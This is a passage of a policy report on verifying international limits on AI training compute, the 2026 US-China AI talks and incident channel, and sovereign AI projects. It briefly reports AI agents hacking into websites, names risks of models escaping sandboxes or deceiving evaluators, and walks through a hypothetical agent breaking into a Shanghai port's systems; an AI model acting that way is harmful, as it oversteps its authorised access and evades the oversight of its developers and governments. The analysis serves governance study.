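The last three could start soonest because they need little new technology. The first three could provide more detail, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers have made substantial progress. They also point out that a violator would choose the weakest part of the system. Perfect monitoring of known data centres would therefore achieve little if a country could build unknown ones.

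The RAND study's methods would not necessarily detect a small violation of MIRI's limits, because the study deals with thousands of advanced chips working for several months. About 320 H100s could reach the proposed ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. This assumes that each H100 achieves 40% of its speed of about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and so completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

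The other study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), compares several kinds of agreement and assesses whether governments could verify each one today and whether they could after five years of serious preparation.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
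| Share AI chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A ban on large training runs belongs in the fourth row, but Scher and colleagues at MIRI believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different kinds of verification. MIRI would put inspectors in data centres immediately and switch off whatever they could not check. Harack and colleagues want a system that protects military and commercial secrets. Governments are much more likely to accept such a system, but it does not exist yet.

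Both groups prefer, at least at first, to attach monitoring devices to existing equipment. New security features in the chips would take years to spread through the world's data centres. A rival would also struggle to trust them, since nobody can examine the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Simpler devices outside the chip could be made with older manufacturing technology, and the Oxford group thinks a focused effort might produce them in as little as several months.

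### A starting count that both sides accept

Suppose a country declares two million H100e at 50 sites, and inspectors visit every site and find every chip. They still don't know whether the country has an undeclared fifty-first site. To find out, they need an independent estimate of the country's total, and the last section showed how uncertain such estimates are.

Official records would be of limited help in verifying chip inventories. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that US export records show how many chips companies have shipped over time, but not how many are at a site now. People can also deceive inspectors, as the indictment in the Supermicro smuggling case alleges the defendants did during a visit. By contrast, in 1990 the United States could compare the Soviet declaration of tanks with years of its own intelligence on Soviet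 forces.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, measured how much of the world's stock of frontier chips public researchers had located. It used Epoch AI's data, which put the total at 20.2 million chips, apparently counted in H100 equivalents (H100e). Researchers had identified the facilities that housed about three million of them, or 15%. They had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but knowing a chip's owner does not necessarily reveal its location.

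The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million that Epoch attributed to China without naming a company. The traced chips make up 78% of the total, the same share that seven American companies own. Public evidence about ownership is therefore best for the United States, which discloses the most, and weakest for China, whose declaration American negotiators would most want to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the untraced chips, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. Coverage of locations has since improved to 46%, which Epoch estimated in December 2026, although the counting method may differ.

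The smaller the sites that matter, the harder it is to find the rest. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can usually pick out. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, fewer people know about them, and there are many more to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

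Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most sites of at least 10,000 H100e if the owners are not hiding them, but that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. The 10,000 H100e threshold rests on a single public experiment, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. However, if a state is trying to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

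The choice of training limit therefore determines how complete the inventory must be. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that contain a ban, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table uses the earlier assumptions for an H100.

| Ban on training runs above | Proposals that use it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Chance of finding a site that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI | 320 | Poor |
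| 10^25 FLOP | One other | 3,200 | Uncertain |
| 10^27 FLOP | Two others | 320,000 | Very good |

A developer willing to wait a year would need only about a quarter as many chips, so even the highest limit would not completely rule out violations. But a government trying to break that limit would need a very large site or a group of sites, which would be hard to hide. MIRI's limit would require an inventory accurate to within a few hundred chips per country. Scher and colleagues themselves expect clusters below 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find.

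Current knowledge falls far short of that standard. The low and high ends of Epoch's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. If those chips exist, and each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilization, they could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. Because of the uncertainty about smuggling alone, a training run some 400 times that size, or 4,000 times the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban, could therefore go undetected.

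The calculation generously assumes that all the chips work, that one developer controls them, and that they are connected fast enough to train a single model. In fact, smuggled chips have gone to many buyers, and the Apertus 1.5 team did not reach the assumed 40% of rated speed in its main training stages. But relaxing these assumptions changes little, because a developer could reach 10^25 FLOP with only 3,200 of the 1.3 million chips. At half the assumed speed, it would need 6,400, or about 0.5% of them.

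Public estimates could still show that a Chinese declaration of, say, 500,000 H100e for the end of 2025 was too low, because legal purchases and domestic production alone came to about 1.2 million. But totals of 1.6 million and 2.6 million would both have looked plausible, and an undeclared million H100e could have performed 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. Negotiators can use the estimates to choose a realistic limit and decide where inspectors should look first, but not to establish a country's baseline or certify that it has no undeclared chips.

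Some proposals avoid the problem by monitoring only newly made chips. This is practical because few companies make chips and memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring to remain practical even if the training limit falls. World production is also growing so fast that the old chips will soon be a small part of the total. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They are right for as long as the chips work, because a million hidden H100s could perform the same number of operations whether they made up 5% or 1% of the world's stock. But old chips wear out, and replacements would be hard to obtain in secret, so tracking production from now on would make a later baseline much easier to establish.

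### Three inspections or seven

More access for inspectors can help resolve doubts about a chip count, but governments may disagree about how much to allow. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verification would sometimes require on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

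In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) draws a lesson for AI from this dispute. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate rather than a scientific result, and inspections that reduced the doubt also created opportunities for spying. The two governments disagreed about procedures and wording as well, so the gap between three and seven was not the only reason for the failure.

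Daley applies this to an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a laboratory has, how it connects them, how heavily it uses them and what it runs on them. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centres serve its intelligence agencies. A missile in a silo is easy to tell apart from civilian equipment, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre falls between the two because it is large and visible, but the same chips can do both permitted and prohibited work.

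Daley thinks better analysis does not solve this, because the software that detects a violation can also extract secrets from harmless records. A long series of compliance reports might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better tools. If governments restrict the information to prevent this, some doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

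The problem seems less severe for counting chips than for monitoring their use. Baker and colleagues regard declarations of ownership as less sensitive than declarations of use, because use records contain a company's most valuable models and methods. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was surely at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. But a chip register, unlike a list of missile bases, could embarrass China by exposing smuggling. American investigators could use serial numbers to identify smuggled chips and perhaps trace their suppliers. China would probably want an amnesty, or a register that only a neutral body could read.

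Daley also considers when a leading country would accept monitoring. If each side expects the other to catch up eventually, both benefit from knowing what the other is doing and from avoiding a panicked response to a surprise. But a country that expects its temporary lead to become permanent would give up part of its advantage by accepting scrutiny, so it would have little reason to join an agreement that the country behind would welcome.

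At present this argument mainly concerns the United States, which has most of the world's compute and the better models. American officials have reason to refuse an agreement if they believe that the first country to build a much more powerful system will stay ahead permanently. They have more reason to accept one if they consider that US models lead Chinese models by only about six months, and how China has kept that gap small. The comparisons in the last section can therefore affect how attractive an agreement looks, although they can't prove that a future lead would be short. MIRI's argument applies however long a lead would last. If both governments became convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither would see any benefit in building it first or protecting a lead.

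### Checking more while revealing less

The simplest reply to Daley is to collect information that is less sensitive, such as a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which trusted servers send a signal to a chip and measure how long it takes to respond. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to travel there and back, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it, and so cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because network delays can make a nearby chip answer slowly too.

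Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks as potentially very effective and not invasive, but the method is new and gives little information about chips in transport or storage. On-site inspections are also effective and already familiar, but they cost more and are more intrusive. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using both, with continuous location checks and inspectors who follow up on anything suspicious. They designed these measures for US export controls and suggest that governments could test them for that purpose before relying on them in an AI agreement.

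Congress may soon provide such a test. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to prohibited destinations. In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this. Eastland reported in December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still had to pass (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

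The law might not produce much location data. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, such as location signals or "periodic" inspections, and gives it up to a year to impose a requirement. A system for American exports would also leave out Huawei's chips, and China would be unlikely to accept a system that only the US government controlled. For a treaty, the two governments would have to run the servers jointly or trust a third party to run them.

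Inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location what it is doing, so researchers have proposed ways for a data centre to prove facts about its work without handing over the work itself. These usually depend on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The data centre gives inspectors hashes of its code, data and results as it works. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the data centre must produce the matching files.

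In the Oxford group's design, the data centre would send those files to a neutral facility that both countries had helped build and secure. Computers there would test whether the work complied with the agreement, and inspectors would receive the result without seeing the model or the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes producing the hashes with taps on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other might have altered. A demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

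A government could easily afford that, but the money would pay only for a demonstration. Some chips already have features that let two parties run a computation without seeing each other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes ordinary inspections as usable now, but cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. Even a flawless system would leave part of Daley's problem unsolved, since the timing of the tests could still reveal something about a laboratory's schedule. It also could not check a data centre that inspectors had not found.

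The remaining option is a less demanding agreement, such as the one Daley analyses, under which the two countries would give notice of large training runs and allow some monitoring but could train models as large as they liked. MIRI's draft includes a similar step on the way to a ban, in which the two governments would exchange confidential lists of data centres and their capacities each year and announce major training runs beforehand. Neither government would have to give up a lead or limit the size of its models. An undeclared run would still be a serious breach, but the other side would not have held back its own training in the meantime.

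Public evidence is also more useful for such an agreement if the threshold is high. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 320,000 H100s for 90 days, and a rival could compare the announcement with satellite images of construction and power supply. But the threshold would not stay useful for long. If the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a developer could match that run's capability two years later with about 36,000 H100s, few enough that a determined state might be able to hide them.

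## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to tell each other about serious incidents. Both are confidence-building measures. The two countries have not agreed to announce large training runs in advance or to limit them. A warning is useful only if both governments mean the same thing by an incident and each can find out about one in time. To ensure this, negotiators need to compare the two countries' rules more than their computing power.

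### Three summits in a year

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Camp and Bachman (2025) describe the results as modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons work. In their view, the most significant step came in November 2024, when Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in a statement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

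When Camp and Bachman were writing, President Trump had not said whether he would continue the talks. He visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman then announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, as reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already ran the trade negotiations, also took charge of the AI talks. Their teams met in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23 and held the first session of the AI dialogue, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

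In earlier official talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI's risks, while Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did. Having trade negotiators handle AI is closer to the Chinese approach. Bessent and He can now exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

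Xi came to Washington later that week. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China had the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But Xi told Trump that the two countries had even more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, that they should not guard against each other, and that people must keep control of the technology, as Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026) reports. At the end of the visit, each government published its own list of results, and both lists included another session of the dialogue in the autumn and a channel for AI incidents.

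The year's third summit took place in Shenzhen on November 19, during a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Bessent was due to meet He there to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency channel, and that the talks had so far produced few tangible results. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to American chips. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military action.

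### Comparing the two accounts

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September statements from the White House and Beijing, which match almost word for word on the dialogue and the channel. The White House uses "SI" where Beijing uses "AI", and promises the next session "by November 2026" where Beijing says "in November 2026".

SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It became the official American term on September 29, when he signed the executive order described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The term does not imply any particular level of capability, unlike the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China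 and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), came out within a day and uses "AI" throughout, even in the English text.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What existed after Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Next session by November | Next session in November | One confirmed session, in September |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it | A written promise, with no published definition of an incident |
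| Crisis communication between the armed forces | Work to speed up | Memorandum to follow as soon as possible | A promise to finish negotiating |
| Humans in major military action | Agreed, according to Bessent | Human control of AI in general | A spoken statement by one side |

The military row of the September agreement comes from CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and the Chinese list. This part of the agreement covers crises of any kind, so it is separate from the AI channel, but an accident involving a military AI system could fall under both.

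The channel was not yet working in mid-November. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP article in The Straits Times, described it as an idea that the leaders would try to advance. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the overall relationship and that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. It does not mention the channel opening or a session of the AI dialogue. Bessent evidently spoke to Chinese officials in Shenzhen, since he said afterwards that a scandal at Nvidia had not come up, but this does not establish that the promised session took place.

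When Bloomberg reported on the Shenzhen talks in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Washington had not published its own account. Trump's position is unclear from press reports. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. The two remarks are compatible if the second referred to national rules rather than global ones, but a Chinese negotiator would want him to clarify that.

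### What "involved" might mean

Bessent described the military understanding in more than one way in the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

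The difference between the two versions could be large. If an officer launches a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, the second version is satisfied because a human launched the operation. The first version would require a human to be involved in each choice of target. Neither version specifies how big an operation must be to count as major, or whether an officer who watches a screen and can press a stop button is "involved".

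The 2024 statement was easier to interpret because it covered one class of weapon. It was also easy to accept, since leaders already want to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons. A rule for all major operations would affect far more of the ways armed forces want to use AI. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

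According to Xinhua's readout, Xi asked that AI always remain under human control. That is consistent with Bessent's account, but equally consistent with concern about civilian systems escaping their developers' control. The readout doesn't mention military AI, but this doesn't show that Bessent was wrong, because readouts leave out much of what leaders discuss. Still, military planners in either country could not safely rely on the understanding unless it were written down. The memorandum that the two armed forces have promised to conclude would be an obvious place to do so.

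### What each government's rules cover

A government can pass on only the incidents it hears about, so the usefulness of the channel depends partly on domestic rules.

China's binding rules apply when a company offers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, as a service to the public in mainland China. As Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained to The Indian Express, the company may have to complete a security assessment and file documents with the regulator before launch. After launch, it has to control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service. The rules might not apply, however, to a company that used a model only in its own laboratory.

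China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, addresses more advanced dangers in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. The framework names three risks in particular: models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators, or break out of test environments. TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but the framework is only guidance. In September, China's internet regulator also urged vigilance about advanced models escaping from sandboxes, environments that restrict what a system can reach. TC260 has published one practice guide on AI agents and a draft of another, neither mandatory.

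At the federal level, the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. Its main AI statute, which Congress passed as part of a defence act for 2021, promotes research, creates advisory bodies, and led to a risk management framework that companies may use or ignore (Camp and Bachman). Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. In late September 2026, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

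Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and tries to stop them from getting into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of the company's board receives reports from both and must make sure the problems are fixed. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method.

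| Risk | Chinese sources that name it | American sources that name it |
|---|---|---|
| Models escape from tests or break into other systems | Framework 3.0, internet regulator | White House accord, Bessent |
| Criminals and other private groups misuse AI | Xi, in general terms | White House accord, Bessent |
| Models deceive their evaluators | Framework 3.0 | White House accord, through general monitoring of alignment (whether models do what developers intend) |
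| Models improve themselves | Framework 3.0 | White House accord, through general monitoring of capabilities |

The risk in the first row is the best candidate for early cooperation. Both governments name it, and it has already caused trouble for a third country. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. For the last two risks, China's document is more specific than the American commitments, but it doesn't require Chinese companies to report anything.

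The two countries differ more in outside access to AI laboratories than in the risks they list. Chinese officials can demand to see how a company trained the model behind a public service. The White House accord gives American officials no such power, but it brings in private auditors, who report to the company's own board. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each laboratory, with the same access as an employee to models still in training. Under his proposal, specified dangerous capabilities would trigger checkpoints. Neither country requires this by law.

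### One incident, from the laboratory to the hotline

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent on a Sunday evening. The agent is meant to attack only dummy computers, but someone has misconfigured the test and left the agent connected to the internet. It gets into the scheduling system of a container port in Shanghai, where it is Monday morning.

The two governments would first need to have agreed on what triggers a notice. If notice is due only after harm, the company has nothing to report until the cranes stop. If it is due after any unauthorised entry into a foreign system, the warning could arrive while the agent is still reading files, in time for the port to shut it out. But this threshold would produce many trivial notices, and officials might stop taking them seriously. A compromise would be to require notice whenever an agent enters a system on an agreed list,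 such as those running ports, hospitals and power grids, even if it has done no damage.

The company's own monitoring team would probably learn of the escape first. Under the accord, its findings would go to the internal overseers and the board committee, but none of the four layers provides for reporting them to the government. Other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, might require a report, but to a different office and by a different deadline. The port's engineers would see only an intrusion from an American data centre. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by AFP, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that it was not launching a deliberate attack.

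The company would have to report the event to a designated American office, which would decide whether it met the threshold and notify Beijing. Neither government has said publicly who will send and receive these notices. If the Treasury handles them for the United States because Bessent leads the talks, it will need people who understand AI agents on duty at night and on weekends.

The notice could be short, perhaps giving only the time of the escape, the network addresses the agent used, the systems it is known to have entered, and whether the company has shut it down. The Americans would also say that nobody ordered the intrusion. China could not take this on trust, because a government that had ordered an attack might send the same message. But the port could use the addresses to block the agent and search its own records. If the intrusion continued after the Americans said they had stopped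 it, China would soon know that something in the notice was wrong.

The gaps would be different if the agent belonged to a Chinese company. If the company had not released the agent, China's binding AI rules might not apply, and Framework 3.0 could not force the company to disclose the incident. If the company had published the model's weights, anyone could be running the agent, and the company might not know about the incident. Zhao notes that releasing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Officials in either country would hesitate to admit a failure or reveal what an unreleased model could do, so they would be tempted to read the definitions narrowly.

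| Term | What the two governments would have to settle |
|---|---|
| AI or SI | Whether both words cover the same systems |
| Incident | Whether an attempt counts, or only successful entry or actual harm |
| Uncontrolled | Whether this includes an agent that carries out a lawful order in an unlawful way |
| Origin | Whether the developer's country, the user's or the data centre's gives notice |
| Prompt | Whether the clock starts at the escape, when the company notices, or when the government hears |

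The dispute over names in the first row is also a practical problem. Trump's executive order directed the government to propose a federal definition of SI within 60 days. If the definition covered only the most capable systems, China could count a break-in by an ordinary agent as an AI incident while the United States didn't count it as an SI incident.

The channel could work without identical laws in the two countries. Washington could pass a statute or add a reporting promise to the accord, and Beijing could simply order its companies to report. This would be what the Bennett School calls functional equivalence. A negotiator could test it by giving an American and a Chinese company the same imaginary incident and checking whether both notices arrive within the agreed number of hours.

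### Cooperation during a dispute over chips

Zhao thinks the most practical subjects for cooperation are incident notices, uncontrollable agents, and misuse by private groups or hackers. Both governments already talk about these dangers, so they have something to put in a joint text. A more pessimistic view is that the contest over chips and models will prevent cooperation whatever wording the two sides share. Camp and Bachman put competition first among their three obstacles. They mention DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose release in early 2025 intensified talk of an AI arms race.

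The events of November suggest that rivalry over chips does not rule out all cooperation. After Washington tightened its chip rules on November 16, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures. Yet the summit went ahead three days later, Xi asked for coordination on AI safety, and Bessent returned with his account of a military understanding.

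Bessent was leading the AI talks with China while his department and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule, which he had sought for months. He told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

Events in 2026 give less reason for optimism about how much shared language can achieve. The two governments had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons by 2024, but in 2026 they were still mostly agreeing to talk. They can also use the same phrases to make different demands. When Xi told Trump that the countries should use their strengths in AI and not guard against each other, he was probably also complaining about export controls.

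Amodei's essay faces a similar difficulty because it combines slower development and embedded evaluators with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well as safety. When a reporter asked about calls to slow development, China's Foreign Ministry criticised "threat narratives" and vicious competition. Zhao points out that the ministry was responding to how Americans had presented the idea and did not take a position on any particular mechanism.

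Rivalry probably hinders cooperation most when a government must reveal or give up something valuable. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected to share test methods, which could reveal more than a notice about an escaped agent would. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid contains some of the knowledge the model would need, and a rival could train on it. The two sides might begin by exchanging descriptions of their procedures while keeping the test questions secret.

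Verified limits on training would require the most from both countries. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. He also thought that confidence in the American lead made it easier for Trump to approve the talks. This is compatible with Daley's argument that a country expecting a permanent lead would refuse scrutiny, because a confident leader can agree to talks and still refuse monitoring.

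The other two obstacles in the Sandia study are disagreement about the role of the United Nations and differences in the values each country wants AI rules to reflect. The 2026 talks have avoided the first by involving only two governments. Differences in values, such as those over censorship, matter less for an incident channel than for a general set of principles, since both countries want to know when a foreign agent is inside a port.

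Camp and Bachman also suggested four ways forward. They proposed a leaders' summit with AI on the agenda, and three have since taken place. They wanted an official dialogue on military uses of AI, and Bessent's announcement is at least a step towards one. They recommended bringing more scientists and engineers into unofficial talks, some of which officials also attend, and offered their own laboratory as an organiser. This still seems worth doing, because engineers could settle several of the definitions in the table above more easily than trade officials could. Their last suggestion was to work with Britain and Japan if cooperation with China became impossible.

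No source shows that Camp and Bachman's study, or any other comparative research, shaped the talks. Camp and Bachman record that Trump had already expressed interest in visiting China and hosting Xi, and a discussion of military AI was a natural next step after the 2024 statement. Neither the Chinese list of results nor the reports of Bessent's remarks mention a comparison of strategies, chips or laws. Officials on both sides presumably have private assessments of each other. Bessent told CNBC that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, but he did not say what he based this on.

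## Sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China

Governments outside the United States and China take no part in the talks between the two, yet most of them depend on one or the other for AI chips and models. Many now back sovereign AI projects. CNAS, a Washington think tank, has published an index of these projects since April 2026. An ally could use the index to find out who is building what, but it would need a different kind of comparison to find out who could keep building after a dispute with a supplier.

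### What CNAS counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it meets three criteria. The government must give material support, such as money, land or computing time, and a document such as a contract or law must record its role. The project must openly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, whether for security, the economy or culture. It must also produce infrastructure, a model or a dataset of some size. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If it isn't, CNAS staff judge whether the project is large enough from signs such as the hardware or the size of the model. They set the minimums low to avoid mistaking a poor country's small budget for a lack of ambition.

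Other rules affect the totals. The chips must be in the country or, for a regional programme, in the region. Supercomputers that predate December 2022 count only if they have since received new investment or upgrades for AI. Regulations and routine purchases of commercial AI services don't count. For each project, CNAS records the layer (infrastructure, models or data), the status (from announced to operational) and the partners. It counts a company as a partner if its technology is essential to the project, even without a formal partnership. CNAS also grades the reliability of its evidence but keeps the grades private, so readers can't tell which entries are well documented and which barely qualified.

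The CNAS index leaves out the United States and China because it is meant to track other countries. It therefore can't help the two rivals compare themselves with each other, but it is useful to a middle power looking for partners.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, based on version 2.0 of its dataset. Governments began 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 of the previous six months. Infrastructure makes up 80% of the new projects and data only 5%. India has the most projects, with 11, and ten countries account for nearly 40% of the total, while 40% of the countries have only one project each.

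Few governments try to build a competitive model from nothing. Most model projects that disclose their origins adapt a foreign model whose weights are free to download, and three-fifths of those foreign models are American. The sample is small because CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's website, identifies the base model for only 25 of about 63 model projects. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25. Chinese models, largely absent before 2025, now appear in six countries. Another 21 projects train models from scratch. CNAS puts these at about 40% of all model projects, although 21 out of 63 is a third.

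### Why the number of projects is not capacity

Each of these entries in the index counts as one project:

| Project | Chips | Disclosed budget | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, UAE | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells | $3.54 billion | Operational |
| Helios, Poland | 464 from Nvidia | None | Operational |
| Adastra2, France | 112 from AMD | $26 million | Operational |
| African Compute Initiative, South Africa | Not disclosed | $4.2 million | In development |

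If a Blackwell has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, the Abu Dhabi cloud has about 10,000 H100 equivalents, more than 20 times as much as Poland's Helios. A country with one project like Abu Dhabi's could therefore have more than twice as much compute as a country with ten like Helios.

Spending is not a much better measure. Even at $50,000 each, 4,000 chips would cost $200 million, so the Abu Dhabi budget must cover much more than chips. CNAS also warns that its spending totals mix early plans with signed contracts and money already spent, which weakens its finding that the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment.

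The index's counting rules can make countries that cooperate look inactive. A shared regional programme, such as the European language-model project OpenEuroLLM, gets a single entry. If ten countries pooled their money for one large programme, they might add one project to the index, whereas ten small national programmes would add ten. The index also excludes purely private data centres, regardless of size.

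Projects that disclose no foreign partner may still depend on foreign technology. Their share rose from 31% in April to 37% in the August version, but this does not necessarily show growing independence. For example, Spain's entry for 1HealthAI, a planned supercomputer in Galicia, lists only Spanish and European partners and does not yet specify the chips, which will very probably be foreign. Among the projects that do disclose a foreign partner, four-fifths have an American one, and Nvidia supplies 45% of all the infrastructure projects.

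### Three ways to map dependence

In their Brookings report, Tanner and colleagues start from the layers of the AI stack instead of from projects. They suggest that governments ask four questions about each layer. Would a disruption there delay everything else? Could the government improve its position within three to five years? Are there real alternatives to the current supplier? If not, could better contracts, a wider choice of suppliers or a different technical design reduce the risk?

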